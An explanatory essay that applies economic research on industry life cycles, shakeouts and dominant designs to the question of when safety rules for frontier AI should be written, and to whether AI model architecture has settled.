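# Industry life cycles and the timing of safety governance in AI

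## How industries pass through phases, and why timing matters for safety rules

An industry life cycle is the sequence of entry, experiment, standardisation, exit and maturity that many new industries pass through. The American car industry is the standard example. More than a hundred firms made cars in the United States for at least five years, and the number in business at one time peaked at 75 in 1923. According to Utterback's *Innovation and Industrial Evolution in Manufacturing Industries*, 23 of those firms had left or merged within two years. Another 20 disappeared during the Depression.

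It matters when in this sequence a regulator writes a safety rule for a new product. Early on, the regulator faces many small companies whose products have little in common, but thirty years later it may face five large ones selling nearly the same thing. Scholars have described this change in two main ways, one based on the product and the other on the number of firms.

### Phases of the product

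William Abernathy and James Utterback, who studied how manufacturers innovate, worked out the product-based account in the 1970s. It has three phases: fluid, transitional and specific.

In the fluid phase, the product is crude, expensive and unreliable, but it does something that a few buyers badly want. Makers can change it often and cheaply because they build it with skilled workers and general-purpose tools. Nobody is sure what the product is for or which line of research will succeed, and buyers and makers often cannot define good performance in numbers. Ford was in this phase between 1905 and 1909, when it developed and sold five different engines with two to six cylinders, each testing a new idea.

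The transitional phase begins as users and makers gain experience. At least one design becomes stable enough to sell in volume, more firms join in, and firms can start to justify larger research budgets because they have a clearer idea of what to develop. In the specific phase, the product is standard and firms compete on price. They have bought special-purpose machinery, so even a small change to the product can force changes all along the production line. Few firms remain (Utterback writes that "four or five is a typical number"), and their market shares hold steady.

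An industry moves from experiment to standard product through a dominant design, the product architecture that most producers adopt and that later improvements build on. Ford's was the Model T, and within 15 years the company was making two million engines of that one design a year. A dominant design need not be the best on any one measure. The Douglas DC-3, the 1930s airliner that became aviation's dominant design, was the most economical plane that was also large, fast and able to fly far, though other aircraft of its day surpassed it in size, speed or range. Commercial aircraft design then saw no major innovation from 1936 until the jets of the 1950s, but small refinements to the DC-3 halved the operating cost per passenger-mile.

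The boundaries between phases are imprecise. In Utterback's chapter, the specific phase begins when a dominant design emerges, while Afuah and Utterback (1995), in *Dynamic Competitive Strategies*, place that event within the transitional phase. An observer who sees a dominant design can conclude that the fluid phase is over, but should be wary of concluding much more. The sequence can also start again. Cray Research and Control Data dominated supercomputers until the 1980s, when new companies entered with smaller machines and then with machines that ran many processors in parallel, and the number of producers rose again.

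### Stages in the number of firms

The economists Michael Gort and Steven Klepper based their five stages on producers rather than the product. The stages depend on net entry, which is the number of firms joining a market in a year minus the number leaving it. *The Evolution of Markets and Entry, Exit and Survival of Firms* (Agarwal and Gort, 1996) applied the scheme to 25 products, using a trade register to follow every firm from each product's first sale to 1991. The table gives the paper's averages, with entry and exit as a share of the firms present the year before.

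| Stage | Number of producers | Average length in years | Entry per year | Exit per year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | One, or at most several | 9.8 | 39% | 8% |
| 2 | Rises, first faster and then more slowly | 13.7, then 5.8 | 21% | 5% |
| 3 | Level | 6.4 | 6% | 7% |
| 4 | Falls, first faster and then more slowly | 10.1, then 7.1 | 5% | 11% |
| 5 | No steady trend | 15.0 (to 1991) | 9% | 6% |

The 39% figure for stage 1 means little, because adding one firm to a market of two is already a 50% rise. The stage lengths also don't add up to a typical life cycle, because many products skip the plateau of stage 3. The exit column is more informative. Few firms are still entering by stage 4, but the total falls mainly because more firms leave. According to *A Model of Diffusion in the Production of an Innovation* (Gort and Konakayama, 1978), stage 5 lasts until "some new fundamental disturbance"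 changes the structure of the market, much like the restart Utterback describes.

Stage 4 is the shakeout, in which the number of producers undergoes a large, sustained fall, usually while the industry's output keeps growing. That growth distinguishes a shakeout from the death of an industry. Klepper and Miller (1995), in *Entry, Exit, and Shakeouts in the United-States in New Manufactured Products*, put the usual fall at 50% or more. Klepper and Simons (1997), in *Technological Extinctions of Industrial Firms*, identified cars, tyres, televisions and penicillin as sharp cases. Economists offer several competing explanations, most of which involve technical change that favours large firms.

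*Creative Destruction in Industries* (Jovanovic and Tse, 2006) explains that Gort and Klepper dated the start of a shakeout to when net entry turned negative "for an appreciable length of time", and its end to when the number of firms settled at a lower level. Both dates are easy to identify afterward, but at the time, two years of closures and mergers might be the start of a shakeout or just ordinary fluctuation.

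The two accounts describe separate changes, the product settling and firms disappearing, and one can happen without the other. Utterback expects the number of firms to peak just as the dominant design appears, and this is often a good fit. But when IBM's entry in 1981 set the standard for the personal computer, the number of new entrants went up, as Afuah and Utterback themselves point out.

### How regular the pattern is

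The life cycle is a common pattern, but some industries don't follow it. *Evolutionary trends of industry variables* (Agarwal, 1998) provides the most useful check, covering 33 products up to 1991. For 25 of them, the number of firms rose and then fell as expected. Seven showed no distinct peak, including ball-point pens, contact lenses, heat pumps and video cassette recorders. For the remaining product, the electric shaver, the number of firms peaked so early that the fitted curve missed the rise.

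Three in four is a respectable record, but it is a weaker guide to AI for two reasons. Agarwal gathered new data but took 31 of the 33 products from Gort and Klepper's own pool, so the study is closer to a re-examination than to an independent test. Also, every product is a manufactured good from a register of American manufacturers, and none resembles a service that a company runs from a data centre.

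The timing varies even more than the shape. Among the products that followed the pattern, the number of firms peaked after 10 years for freezers, 11 for nuclear reactors, 34 for paints and 53 for outboard motors. Jovanovic and Tse found that shakeouts came sooner where prices had fallen faster (in their view, a sign of faster technical progress), but their evidence for this covered only eight products. Even if a shakeout in AI were certain, it would be very hard to predict the year.

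In some industries, the number of producers takes decades to start falling. The number of American laser makers grew for 35 years before it began a steady decline, and output grew throughout. *Latent Submarket Dynamics and Industry Evolution* (2014) attributes the delay to separate submarkets, which merged later when one kind of laser could serve many of them. Klepper reviewed the wider evidence in *Industry Life Cycles* (1997) and found that the cycle describes the formative years of many industries, but that others depart from it significantly.

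### Frontier AI and the rules on offer

A modern AI model is a very large set of numbers, called weights, that a computer adjusts during training until the model gives useful outputs. A frontier developer is a company that trains general-purpose models at or near the highest current capability. An open-weight model is one whose trained weights anyone can download and run, so the developer cannot recall the copies.

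Lawmakers need a criterion that is easier to measure than "highest capability". California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, whose text AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025) reproduces, counts a general-purpose model as "frontier" if its training took more than 10^26 arithmetic operations. The act places its heaviest duties on developers with annual revenues above $500 million. A fixed threshold becomes outdated as computers improve, so from 2027 the act requires a state department to report every year on whether the definitions still fit.

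Governments and companies have seven main instruments for making such models safer, and they run roughly from light to heavy:

- voluntary standards, which developers adopt by choice and can drop without breaking the law;
- disclosure duties, under which a developer must publish its safety plans and risk assessments;
- incident reporting, under which it must tell the authorities when something goes wrong (in California within 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger);
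- liability, which lets a court make the developer pay for harm that its model causes;
- testing before release, in which the developer or an outside body checks a model for dangerous abilities before customers get it;
- licences, which forbid a developer to train or release certain models without official permission;
- limits on pace, or speed limits, which cap how fast the scale or capability of models may rise in a given period.

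In practice, lawmakers mix liability and licensing. A Senate draft reported in September would give AI companies a duty of care, which is a form of liability, and let the federal government block unsafe models, which is close to licensing (Stan, 2026, *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*).

### Feasible and effective

People who say it is "too early to regulate AI" may mean that nobody yet knows what rule to write, that no legislature would pass one, or that a rule would do more harm than good. The first two are doubts about feasibility, which is whether someone can write, pass and enforce the rule. The third is a doubt about effectiveness, which is whether the rule would change outcomes without imposing too great a burden. A rule can be feasible without being effective, and vice versa.

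A safety rule can stall even after it has been drafted. *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) reports that House committees approved eleven AI bills over the summer of 2026, but none had reached the floor by mid-September. One of them would require outside audits, incident reports and transparency from developers of advanced AI. Such a law might work very well, but it can't protect anyone until Congress passes it.

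California, New York and Illinois have gone further, enacting laws on transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting for frontier AI, according to the American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026). Disclosure duties are therefore feasible, but their effect is much less certain. California requires a large developer to publish a safety framework and follow it, but lets the developer define the thresholds at which it considers a model dangerous. A company could comply and still take much the same risks as before, unless publicity or the fear of a lawsuit changed its mind. The institute defends transparency as the right starting point because the technology changes faster than detailed rules can follow. That is a good argument against writing detailed rules now, but it doesn't show how much the lighter rules achieve.

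An industry's phase affects both how easily firms can comply with a safety rule and how well regulators can write one. In the fluid phase, makers can change their products cheaply, so complying costs them little, but regulators have no settled measure of performance to work with. A design standard, which says how a product must be built, is especially risky then because it may fix in law a design that the market is about to abandon. A performance standard, which says what result the product must achieve, avoids that risk but requires a result that someone can measure. In the specific phase, those measures exist and inspectors have only a few firms to visit. But by then every change is expensive, and the surviving firms have the money and the motive to shape the rules in their own favour, which is known as regulatory capture. Students of technology policy call this problem the Collingridge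 dilemma, in which a technology is easiest to control before people know enough about it to regulate it well.

If the AI industry follows the usual course, the timing of safety rules depends on which phase it is in and whether that phase favours acting or waiting. The choice between acting and waiting may well differ for each policy instrument. A government can collect incident reports without knowing what a safe model looks like, but a licensing scheme requires a test that a model can pass or fail.

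## Why the number of firms rises and then collapses

The United States had 105 television makers in 1949 and 21 four decades later. In *Entry and Entrants in Innovative New Industries*, Klepper counted producers in several industries with especially severe shakeouts. The later figures in the table are from the end of each series, which is in the 1960s for cars, about 1980 for tyres and the late 1980s for televisions.

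| Product | Peak number of US producers | Year | Later number | Fall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cars | 272 | 1909 | 9 | 97% |
| Tyres | 278 | 1922 | 43 | 85% |
| Televisions | 105 | 1949 | 21 | 80% |

Counts of firms differ between sources. Utterback's count of car makers, which peaked in 1923, seems to leave out short-lived companies, whereas Klepper tried to identify every entrant. This difference moves the peak by 14 years. For tyres, John Dick's 1979 thesis at the University of Akron put the peak at 178 firms in 1920, a hundred fewer than Klepper found in a trade register. All the counts show a steep fall, but arguments that depend on the exact year of a peak need some caution.

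Buenstorf and Klepper report in *Submarket Dynamics and Innovation* that tyre output grew strongly until 1929, by which time the number of makers had already dropped to 122. Shrinking demand therefore doesn't explain the fall, and the question is why a growing market would support fewer firms.

### Large firms gain more from research

*Entry, Exit, Growth, and Innovation over the Product Life Cycle* (Klepper, 1996) attributes the shakeout to increasing returns to R&D, which favour large firms because they spread the cost of an improvement over more sales. If an engineer cuts the cost of making a tyre by one dollar, a company that makes 1,000 tyres a year saves $1,000 annually and one that makes a million saves $1 million, but the engineer's salary is the same at both.

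Let a firm make Q units and spend r on research, and let l(r) be the amount by which the research lowers the cost of each unit. The firm's net gain from research is

Q·l(r) − r

Klepper assumes that more research always helps, but that each extra dollar helps less than the one before. One function with this shape is l(r) = a√r, where a measures how good the firm is at research. The firm should keep spending until one more dollar of research saves one dollar of production cost, which happens when Qa/(2√r) = 1. Solving for r gives a best budget of a²Q²/4. The total saving is then a²Q²/2, and subtracting the budget leaves a net gain of a²Q²/4, equal to the budget. Because Q is squared, doubling output quadruples both the budget and the net gain.

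With a set at 0.1, three firms of equal talent would do as follows.

| Units made | Best research budget | Saving per unit | Net gain | Net gain per unit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | $2,500 | $5 | $2,500 | $2.50 |
| 2,000 | $10,000 | $10 | $10,000 | $5 |
| 4,000 | $40,000 | $20 | $40,000 | $10 |

The factor of four is specific to the square-root curve, but under any curve with diminishing returns, the bigger firm spends more on research and gains more per unit.

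In Buenstorf and Klepper's version of the model, a firm's profit is (price − common unit cost + its own research saving) × output, minus what it spends on research and growth. The research saving applies to every unit, so larger firms gain more from it, which eventually drives small firms out. One key assumption is that firms copy each other's improvements for free after one period, so no firm stays ahead by keeping a secret. Another is that fast growth is expensive, because a firm has to win customers and absorb new workers and machines. A company that started five years earlier is therefore usually still bigger than an equally able latecomer.

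At first, few firms make the product and its price is high. A newcomer can start small and still earn a profit, so the number of firms rises. Their combined output pushes the price down until even the most talented newcomer, which has to start small, would lose money. Entry then stops. The established firms continue to expand because research is still profitable for them, and the price keeps falling relative to cost.

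Suppose the price has fallen to $3 below the unit cost of a firm that does no new research. Of the three firms in the table, the largest still makes $7 a unit and the middle one $2, before any spending on growth. The smallest loses 50 cents a unit and has to leave the market, even if it is as good at research as ever. This can happen without an invention or other outside event to trigger it.

A smaller firm can make up for its size, within limits, by being better at research. The net gain per unit is a²Q/4, so a firm twice as good at research can match a rival four times as large. In the model, the first firms to leave are therefore those that entered late and are weak at research. Klepper also predicted that surviving firms would put more of their effort into making production cheaper, and that the rate and variety of new product ideas would decline as the number of firms fell.

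### One hard innovation, or a settled design

In *The Life-Cycle of a Competitive Industry* (1994), Boyan Jovanovic and Glenn MacDonald attributed the shakeout to a single event, the arrival of a second major invention. In their model, a first invention creates the industry and the number of firms settles down. Years later, the second makes it possible to produce efficiently on a much larger scale. New firms rush in to exploit it, but putting it into practice is hard and many fail. The firms that succeed expand, and their extra output lowers the price until the others could earn more elsewhere and leave.

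Jovanovic and MacDonald fitted this model to the American tyre industry. They found that the number of cars sold did not explain the wave of exits in the 1920s, and pointed instead to the Banbury mixer of 1916, a machine that blends rubber with chemicals. They estimated that other major tyre inventions did not raise the efficient scale of production enough to cause further shakeouts. Their model has a clear advantage over Klepper's 1996 model because it predicts the surge in entry that is common before shakeouts. In the tyre industry, 249 firms entered between 1917 and 1922, just before the collapse.

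*Innovation, competition and industry structure* (Utterback and Suarez, 1993) argues that the number of firms starts to fall when a dominant design emerges. While a product is still changing, investing in specialised machinery is risky because next year's version may need different machines, so small companies can compete on ideas. Once most producers adopt the same architecture, a new design no longer wins a newcomer much business, and large-scale production becomes a safe investment. Competition shifts towards manufacturing and management, and firms that were good at inventing but poor at producing fail.

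The explanations all end with large firms that produce cheaply, as does a later one from Jovanovic and Tse, who link exits to the replacement of ageing equipment. But the explanations differ on what starts the shakeout, which matters to anyone trying to time a rule. If Utterback and Suarez are right, a regulator can watch for a standard design and expect the exits to follow. In Klepper's account, firms may start leaving without any such signal.

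### Why a bigger market may not hold more firms

The economist John Sutton showed in *Technology and Market Structure* (1998) that a market ten times as large need not have room for more producers if firms can keep raising their research spending to win customers.

Suppose, for example, that each firm keeps 30% of its sales revenue after paying for production, and that entering the industry costs a fixed $50 million a year. In a $1 billion market, a firm needs a sixth of all sales to cover that cost, so the market can support six equal firms. If the market grows to $10 billion, a firm needs only a sixtieth of sales, and the market can support sixty.

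Now suppose that buyers switch to the best product, so a firm must match the leader's research budget to keep its customers, and that the leader spends 5% of the whole market's sales on research. In a $1 billion market, the leader's budget is again $50 million, and there is again room for six firms. In a $10 billion market, the budget is $500 million. A firm still needs a sixth of the market to match it, so there is still room for only six firms.

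The argument fails if better research in one part of a market cannot win customers in another. One of Sutton's cases is the flowmeter, an instrument that measures how fast a liquid moves through a pipe. Electromagnetic meters work only with liquids that conduct electricity, so oil pipeline operators won't buy them however much firms spend on improving them. Many firms can survive in such a market, each with its own group of buyers, even if all of them spend heavily on research.

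### Testing the explanations

Klepper and Simons compared the three technological explanations in the car, tyre, television and penicillin industries. For each product, they compiled records of the firms that made it and the innovations in it, from its commercial beginnings through its formative years.

The explanations make different predictions. If a single hard innovation caused a shakeout, that innovation should be visible shortly before the shakeout, and the firms that mastered it should have survived. If a dominant design was the cause, product innovation should fall and process innovation (improvements to how the product is made) should rise at about the time firms begin to exit. If Klepper is right, early and large firms should do most of the innovating and gradually increase their lead over the rest.

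The third pattern fitted best. All four shakeouts were long, and Klepper and Simons found that individual innovations rarely stood out from general technical progress. The leading firms dominated both product and process innovation. Klepper and Simons also disputed some of the designs that Utterback and Suarez had called dominant, and thought that others had appeared at the wrong time to explain the exits.

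In televisions and penicillin, however, product innovation increased after the shakeout began, while process innovation peaked early and then declined, roughly the reverse of what Klepper's model predicted. Klepper and Simons concluded that size gave firms an advantage in both product and process research, but that this advantage did not consistently explain which of the two they pursued. The evidence is therefore stronger for the advantage of size than for Klepper's prediction about how large firms divide their research between products and processes.

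In the most detailed test, Buenstorf and Klepper combined a list of every tyre producer with 12,610 American tyre patents granted between 1901 and 1930. The producers held 2,264 of the patents, and the five largest companies held 78% of those. Only 75 of the 530 firms that had entered by 1930 ever received a patent.

Buenstorf and Klepper found only 17 patents that named the Banbury mixer, and 15 of those were by its inventor, Fernley Banbury. Before 1925, tyre makers received just six patents that mentioned rubber mixing in any form. The company that sold the mixer also helped customers install it in their factories. This evidence weakens the case that the mixer caused the collapse in the number of firms, because Jovanovic and MacDonald's explanation requires an innovation that most firms found hard to put into practice.

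A better candidate was the cord tyre, in which strong parallel threads replaced woven fabric. Woven threads rub against each other and heat up as the tyre bends, so cord tyres lasted longer and burst less often. They made up 10% of sales in 1917, when ten firms produced them, and about 48% by 1922. The low-pressure "balloon" tyre, introduced in 1923, also used the cord design, and by 1925 nearly every tyre sold was a cord tyre.

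Buenstorf and Klepper used survival analysis to test whether this change affected which firms survived, comparing exit rates over time among 162 firms that were in business in 1920. The 122 that already made cord tyres had an annual exit rate 52% lower than the others. Larger cord producers had a lower risk of exit than smaller ones, but size made little difference among the other firms. The research model predicts this pattern, because a large firm gains an advantage only if it can apply its research to a product that people still want.

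The same result counts against an explanation that needs no technical change. *On industry life-cycles* (2001), an article on beer brewing by Michael Horvath, Fabiano Schivardi and Michael Woywode, proposed that good results at existing firms encourage many newcomers to enter, and that many of them leave after discovering they are not good enough. If this were the full explanation, a tyre firm's age would affect its survival but its technology would not. Yet even among firms that entered after 1917, those making cord tyres were 40% less likely to leave in a given year.

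The patents are also evidence against a dominant design as the trigger. Tyre makers' process patents had been rising since 1910 and outnumbered their product patents by 1915, eight years before the balloon tyre and seven before the number of firms peaked. The companies were therefore working on how to make tyres before the product's design had settled.

I would not treat the dominant-design explanation as refuted, though.

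The cord tyre went from half the market to nearly all of it just as the exits began, which looks much like a design becoming dominant. Buenstorf and Klepper themselves say the cord tyre played a large part in the surges of both entry and exit. When its prospects were uncertain, some established firms were slow to adopt it, which left an opening for newcomers. Its sudden takeover then ruined many of the firms that had adopted it late. This account gives one technology a bigger role than Klepper and Simons did in 1997. Klepper also had a stake in the result, because he was helping to test his own theory.

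*Dominant designs, innovation shocks, and the follower's dilemma* (2015), a later study of cars, takes a similar middle position. It argues that exit rates often rise long before a dominant design appears, and that a common cause is a single product that sells unexpectedly well. In the early American car industry, that product was the Model T. Competitors had to decide whether to follow Ford, and the decision depended on how their cost of changing compared with their rivals'.

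On this evidence, a settled design is a poor warning sign for regulators, because firms may already be leaving before anyone can agree that it has settled. A widening gap between firms in size and research spending and a drop in the number of newcomers are both likely to appear earlier.

### Who became the leaders

Early entrants were far more likely to become leading producers. In tyres, 11 of the 105 firms that entered between 1901 and 1911 became leaders, compared with 5 of the 406 that entered between 1912 and 1925. In televisions, Klepper counted 7 leaders among the 72 firms that entered between 1946 and 1948, and only 1 among the 84 that entered between 1949 and 1957. In both industries, about one in ten early entrants became a leader, compared with about one in eighty later entrants. Hardly any firms entered either industry after these periods.

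The leaders also made nearly all the major innovations. Klepper listed 16 by tyre makers between 1895 and 1940, and firms outside the leading group contributed only a quarter share of one. In American television, firms outside the leading group accounted for one and a half of the 24 major innovations between 1946 and 1979.

Early entrants may have been better companies to begin with. Many of the television leaders had been radio manufacturers, and among the 265 radio producers in business when television began, the larger and more experienced ones were more likely to enter the new industry and to survive in it. Klepper's model allows for this by treating research skill as something firms already have when they enter. But the difference in quality means that the one-in-ten figure overstates how much an early start would help an average firm.

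Entering early did not guarantee lasting success either. Early leaders of the car industry included Locomobile and Olds Motor Works, while Ford, Buick and Dodge came later. In semiconductors, General Electric and RCA were among the early leaders, and Intel later joined the top ten. Many successful latecomers were spin-offs, companies founded by people who had left an established firm in the same industry. Klepper thought that spin-offs often began with a good idea that the founders' employer had failed to recognise. Their success fits the formula above, in which a firm that is unusually good at research can match much larger rivals.

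Klepper did not think governments should fight this kind of concentration for its own sake, because a large firm can afford useful research that a small one cannot. But American car, tyre and television makers declined once entry had closed, and he blamed the limited vision of the few companies left.

### Why lasers held out

Klepper called the laser industry the "exception that proves the rule". The industry began in 1961, and the number of American producers did not peak until 1996, at 172.

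For most of that time, lasers were several different products. The material inside a laser determines the wavelength of its light, and the wavelength largely determines what the laser can do. Carbon dioxide lasers cut thick sheets of metal, helium-neon lasers read barcodes, and excimer lasers treat eyes and help make computer chips. A firm that improved one kind gained little in the markets for the others, and more than half of the companies that entered the industry through 1994 made only one of the nine main types. No firm could spread its research budget over the whole industry, so large firms had no decisive advantage.

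That changed after about 1988, when engineers found a practical way to power solid-state lasers, which use crystals, with semiconductor lasers instead of lamps. The new power sources were up to 20 times smaller, made solid-state lasers cheaper and more efficient, and made it practical to convert their light to many other wavelengths. Solid-state lasers could then replace gas and dye lasers in many uses. Their share of all lasers sold, excluding semiconductor lasers, grew from 2% in 1994 to 40% in 2007.

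Firms could now profit across much of the market from research on a single technology, and the number of producers fell by half, to 87 in 2007, while sales kept growing. John Ambroseo, chief executive of the laser maker Coherent, said in 2004 that companies needed critical mass to support their engineering programmes.

The laser industry also helps to separate the effect of starting early from the effect of being a better company. Before 1988, a laser maker's date of entry was not measurably related to its chances of survival. After that, later entrants left the industry sooner. If early entrants had just been better firms, their advantage should have been visible before 1988 too.

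Separate niches may also explain why shakeouts come at such different times. Television makers mostly built similar sets with similar methods, and the number of makers peaked within three years. Early cars ran on steam, electricity or petrol and appealed to different buyers, until the Model T attracted both city and country drivers. The number of car makers peaked about 14 years after the industry began. The number of tyre makers took 26 years to peak, in an industry where the cord tyre was at first mainly a truck product.

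The merging of niches resembles the arrival of a dominant design, but one can happen without the other. In lasers, the new technology led to many more kinds of solid-state laser, with no single standard model. Merging can also allow newcomers to displace established leaders. This happened in computer disk drives, where small drives first sold to makers of new kinds of computer, then improved until they replaced larger drives.

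### How far four cases can go

Klepper described cars, tyres, televisions and penicillin as "extreme cases", chosen from industries already known to have had a severe collapse. They can help explain how a severe shakeout works, but not how often one happens or whether research advantages also exist in industries that kept most of their producers. The cases are also not fully independent, since most early tyres went onto cars, and all four come from American manufacturing in the nineteenth and twentieth centuries.

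Agarwal did a broader check of Gort and Klepper's patterns, using data up to 1991, and found them robust. This supports the general shape of the life cycle, but every explanation discussed here is compatible with a rise and fall. We can also infer little from it about how far the number of firms will fall, since the number of laser makers fell by half and the number of car makers by 97%.

The mechanism is easier to apply to a new industry than the numbers. Klepper's explanation holds only where the benefits of research grow with a firm's sales, growth is slow enough for an early lead to last, and one research programme improves what most customers buy. Each of these conditions can change. After the Second World War, a single type of camera served both serious hobbyists and casual users, but manufacturers later developed separate cameras for each group, and new firms began to enter again.

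A frontier developer can sell the same trained model to programmers, students and call centres, so it resembles a television maker more than an early laser company. If customers came to prefer specialised models that shared little research, the laser comparison would fit better.

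## Whether frontier AI has settled on a dominant design

A settled design is a poor predictor of when firms will leave an industry. It still matters for safety, because some safety tests work on only one kind of product and would no longer apply if AI companies abandoned today's designs.

Anderson and Tushman, in *Technological Discontinuities and Dominant Design* (1990), studied how designs became dominant in cement (1888 to 1980), glass (1893 to 1980) and minicomputers (1958 to 1982). They found that after a technical breakthrough, companies compete with many versions of the new product. Buyers choose among them until one becomes standard, and engineers then make small improvements until another breakthrough restarts the cycle. Minicomputer makers, for example, settled first on 16-bit machines with magnetic-core memory and later on 16-bit machines with semiconductor memory.

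A breakthrough generally led to a single standard unless patents prevented it. The original version never became the standard, and the version that did lagged behind the best technology of its day. Sales peaked only after the standard emerged. The length of the competition between designs depended on how the breakthrough affected existing skills, and Anderson and Tushman expected it to last longer when the breakthrough made those skills obsolete.

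Under one test, a design is dominant if it accounts for more than half of new sales and keeps that share for at least four years. The test is easy to apply to an old industry, but nobody can be sure a design is dominant when it first appears.

### A settled core in an unsettled product

Whether an industry has settled on a dominant design depends on how closely one compares its products, since no two are the same in every detail and all are alike if described broadly enough. Murmann and Frenken (2006), in *Toward a systematic framework for research on dominant designs*, show this with the car. The petrol engine beat steam and electricity to become the dominant way of powering a car in 1902, but the V-8, a particular arrangement of eight cylinders, became the dominant kind of petrol engine only in the 1930s.

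Murmann and Frenken's solution is to treat a product as nested layers, each with its own cycle of rivalry and standardisation. They also class a part as core if it affects many of the things users care about, and as peripheral if it affects few. Suppose a car's engine affects only its speed and its steering only its safety, while its tyres affect both. A new tyre that makes the car faster may also make it less safe, so a change to the tyres is less likely to improve the car overall than a change to the engine or steering. Engineers therefore concentrate on the peripheral parts once an industry has settled the core ones. On this definition, products share a dominant design if they have the same core parts, even if everything else differs.

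Scholars disagree about which industries the concept of a dominant design covers. According to Murmann and Frenken, Utterback and Suarez seem to limit it to manufacturing, while Anderson and Tushman apply it to any technology free of patent interference. Only the broader view covers AI services.

### The network

Modern language models are built on the transformer, a type of neural network that Google researchers introduced in 2017. It splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and uses attention to work out which earlier tokens matter for predicting the next one. Before 2017, most language systems used recurrent networks, which read text in order and keep a running memory of it. Transformers led most of the field's rankings within two years, according to *Transformer-Based Language Models Across Domain Verticals* (2026). They then spread to images. *Demystifying the Evolution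 of Neural Networks with BOM Analysis* (2025), a study of 55,997 code repositories, found that the pairing of transformers with computer vision first appeared in 2020, at a share of 8%, and grew to 20% by 2023.

The best recent count comes from AI researcher Sebastian Raschka's public gallery of model designs. In early December 2026, his *Attention Mechanism Distribution* listed 138 language models, only one of which, xLSTM 7B, had no attention layers. The gallery relies on published reports and configurations, so it provides little information about closed models, whose developers keep most of the details secret. It also counts designs rather than sales. Language models became a mass product when OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022. Even if transformers have made up most sales since then, they passed Anderson and Tushman's four-year mark only in November 2026.

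Companies now build modified versions of the original transformer, which fits the finding that breakthroughs never become standards unaltered. Only four of Raschka's 138 models rely mainly on the classic form of attention. To save memory, 96 others use versions in which groups of attention units share stored data, and 36 use a version that compresses the data.

Most large open-weight models are now also mixtures of experts. Each layer of such a model contains many small sub-networks, called experts, and a router picks a few of them for each token. DeepSeek V3 has 671 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a model) but uses only 37 billion for each token. ByteByteGo's *How Open-Weight Models Changed the AI Landscape* describes every major open-weight frontier model of 2025 and 2026 as a mixture-of-experts transformer. The share of parameters used for each token still varies widely,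 from 2.9% to 20.8% among the 75 such models in Raschka's *Percent Active Parameters per Token*.

Attention itself is changing more. With full attention, computation grows with the square of the text's length. One remedy is a sliding window, in which a layer attends to only the last few thousand tokens. A more radical one is to replace most attention layers with layers that keep a small running memory, much like recurrent networks. These layers are worse at retrieving an exact earlier passage, so designers usually keep full attention in some layers, often one in four. Raschka (2026) reports in *A Dream of Spring for Open-Weight LLMs* that Ant Group's Ling 2.5, one of these hybrids, processes 32,000-token texts 3.5 times as fast as a conventional model of the same size.

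Hybrids are becoming more common. None of the 11 mixture-of-experts models in Raschka's list from before September 2025 was a hybrid, but 20 of the 64 released between then and mid-October 2026 were. Almost every designer still uses attention, but if this trend continues, the standard network of 2030 might use it only sparingly.

*The Giant Hippocampus* (2026) points out that the field converged on the transformer in conditions that favored it, because engineers had learned to train transformers across thousands of chips at once. A better kind of network might lack that advantage, and it would have to compete with the chips, software and skills developed around the transformer as well as with the transformer itself.

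### Training and reasoning

Developers have largely agreed on the order of training. They first pretrain a model to predict the next token in an enormous body of text. They then train it on examples of good answers and use reinforcement learning, which rewards outputs that people judge to be good or that pass automatic checks.

Developers agree much less on the recipe within each stage of training. Moonshot, a Chinese developer, trained Kimi K2.5 on a mixture of text and images from early in pretraining. StepFun trained Step 3.5 Flash to predict three extra tokens at each step, while DeepSeek V3 had predicted one extra token and Kimi K2.5 none. Raschka thinks that data and training recipes probably explain more of the difference in performance between models than architecture does.

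If frontier AI has settled on a dominant design, it departs from one of Anderson and Tushman's results. In cement, glass and minicomputers, most technical progress came while designs were still competing. Language models have improved enormously while the core of the network stayed much the same. Rapid progress is therefore weak evidence that AI's design is still open.

Many models now also reason at run time by writing out intermediate steps before answering, and some let the user choose how much effort the model uses. Some researchers are trying to move part of this work out of the text with looped transformers, which run data through the same layers several times before producing the next token. *LLM Architecture Gallery Changelog* (Raschka, 2026) lists one example, ByteDance's Ouro-Thinking, which was added to the gallery in September. It has only 2.6 billion parameters, so it does not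 show that frontier developers have adopted the idea.

### Interfaces and agents

Most people use AI through a chat window, and most software uses it through a programming interface that accepts and returns text. The programming interfaces are similar enough that the service OpenRouter can pass a developer's request to models from many companies. A standard interface can be a core part of a design in Murmann and Frenken's sense, because it lets engineers change the model and the application independently.

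The design of agents, which are AI systems that use software tools to carry out tasks in several steps, is much less settled. Companies have partly agreed on how to connect agents to tools and data. Anthropic released the Model Context Protocol, a common format for these connections, in November 2024, and OpenAI and Google adopted it in 2025. Standards often win this way, because each company that adopts a protocol makes it more useful to the next. But a connection format doesn't determine how an agent should remember earlier work, how many agents should share a task, or when an agent must stop and ask a person.

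*At the base, the architecture wars are over*, an August 2026 newsletter article from The Integrated Intelligence, describes convergence at the base while the layers above have opened up, so that a customer who once chose a brand now has six separate choices to make. MIT Sloan Management Review's *Building on AI's Unfinished Foundation* also describes the technology and institutions around AI as unsettled, and advises companies to build things that would survive a change of architecture.

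### Is this the car industry of the 1900s?

Karim Lakhani, a professor at Harvard Business School, argued in a 2026 post that "the dominant design for AI hasn't emerged". In extracts published by the investment firm Marcellus, he calls the present a period of "structured ferment" and says it is too early to know whether transformers will dominate or become one branch among several. He adds that some firms may already be building lasting advantages in computing power, distribution and experience while the technology is still unsettled.

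Lakhani compares AI with the car industry of 1926, which he describes as having hundreds of firms and competing designs, but the date doesn't fit that description. The number of American car makers peaked in 1909 by Klepper's count and in 1923 by Utterback's narrower one. By 1926, the petrol engine had been dominant for 24 years and the shakeout was well under way. Taken literally, the comparison would mean that AI is in the middle of a shakeout, which Lakhani says has not happened.

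Elsewhere in the same post, he places AI in "the equivalent of the 1900s in Klepper's automobile data", which suits his argument far better because the number of car makers was still rising then. The rest of his reasoning doesn't depend on the 1926 date.

Car makers had settled on petrol by 1902, but Ford kept experimenting with engines for several more years and new firms kept entering the industry. AI looks similar, with a settled core principle and a great deal of experiment around it. Lakhani's view that the design is still open is well supported for the product as a whole, especially for agents. It is less convincing for the architecture itself, which he calls "genuinely open", because 137 of 138 published designs use attention. The rise of hybrids is the best evidence for that claim.

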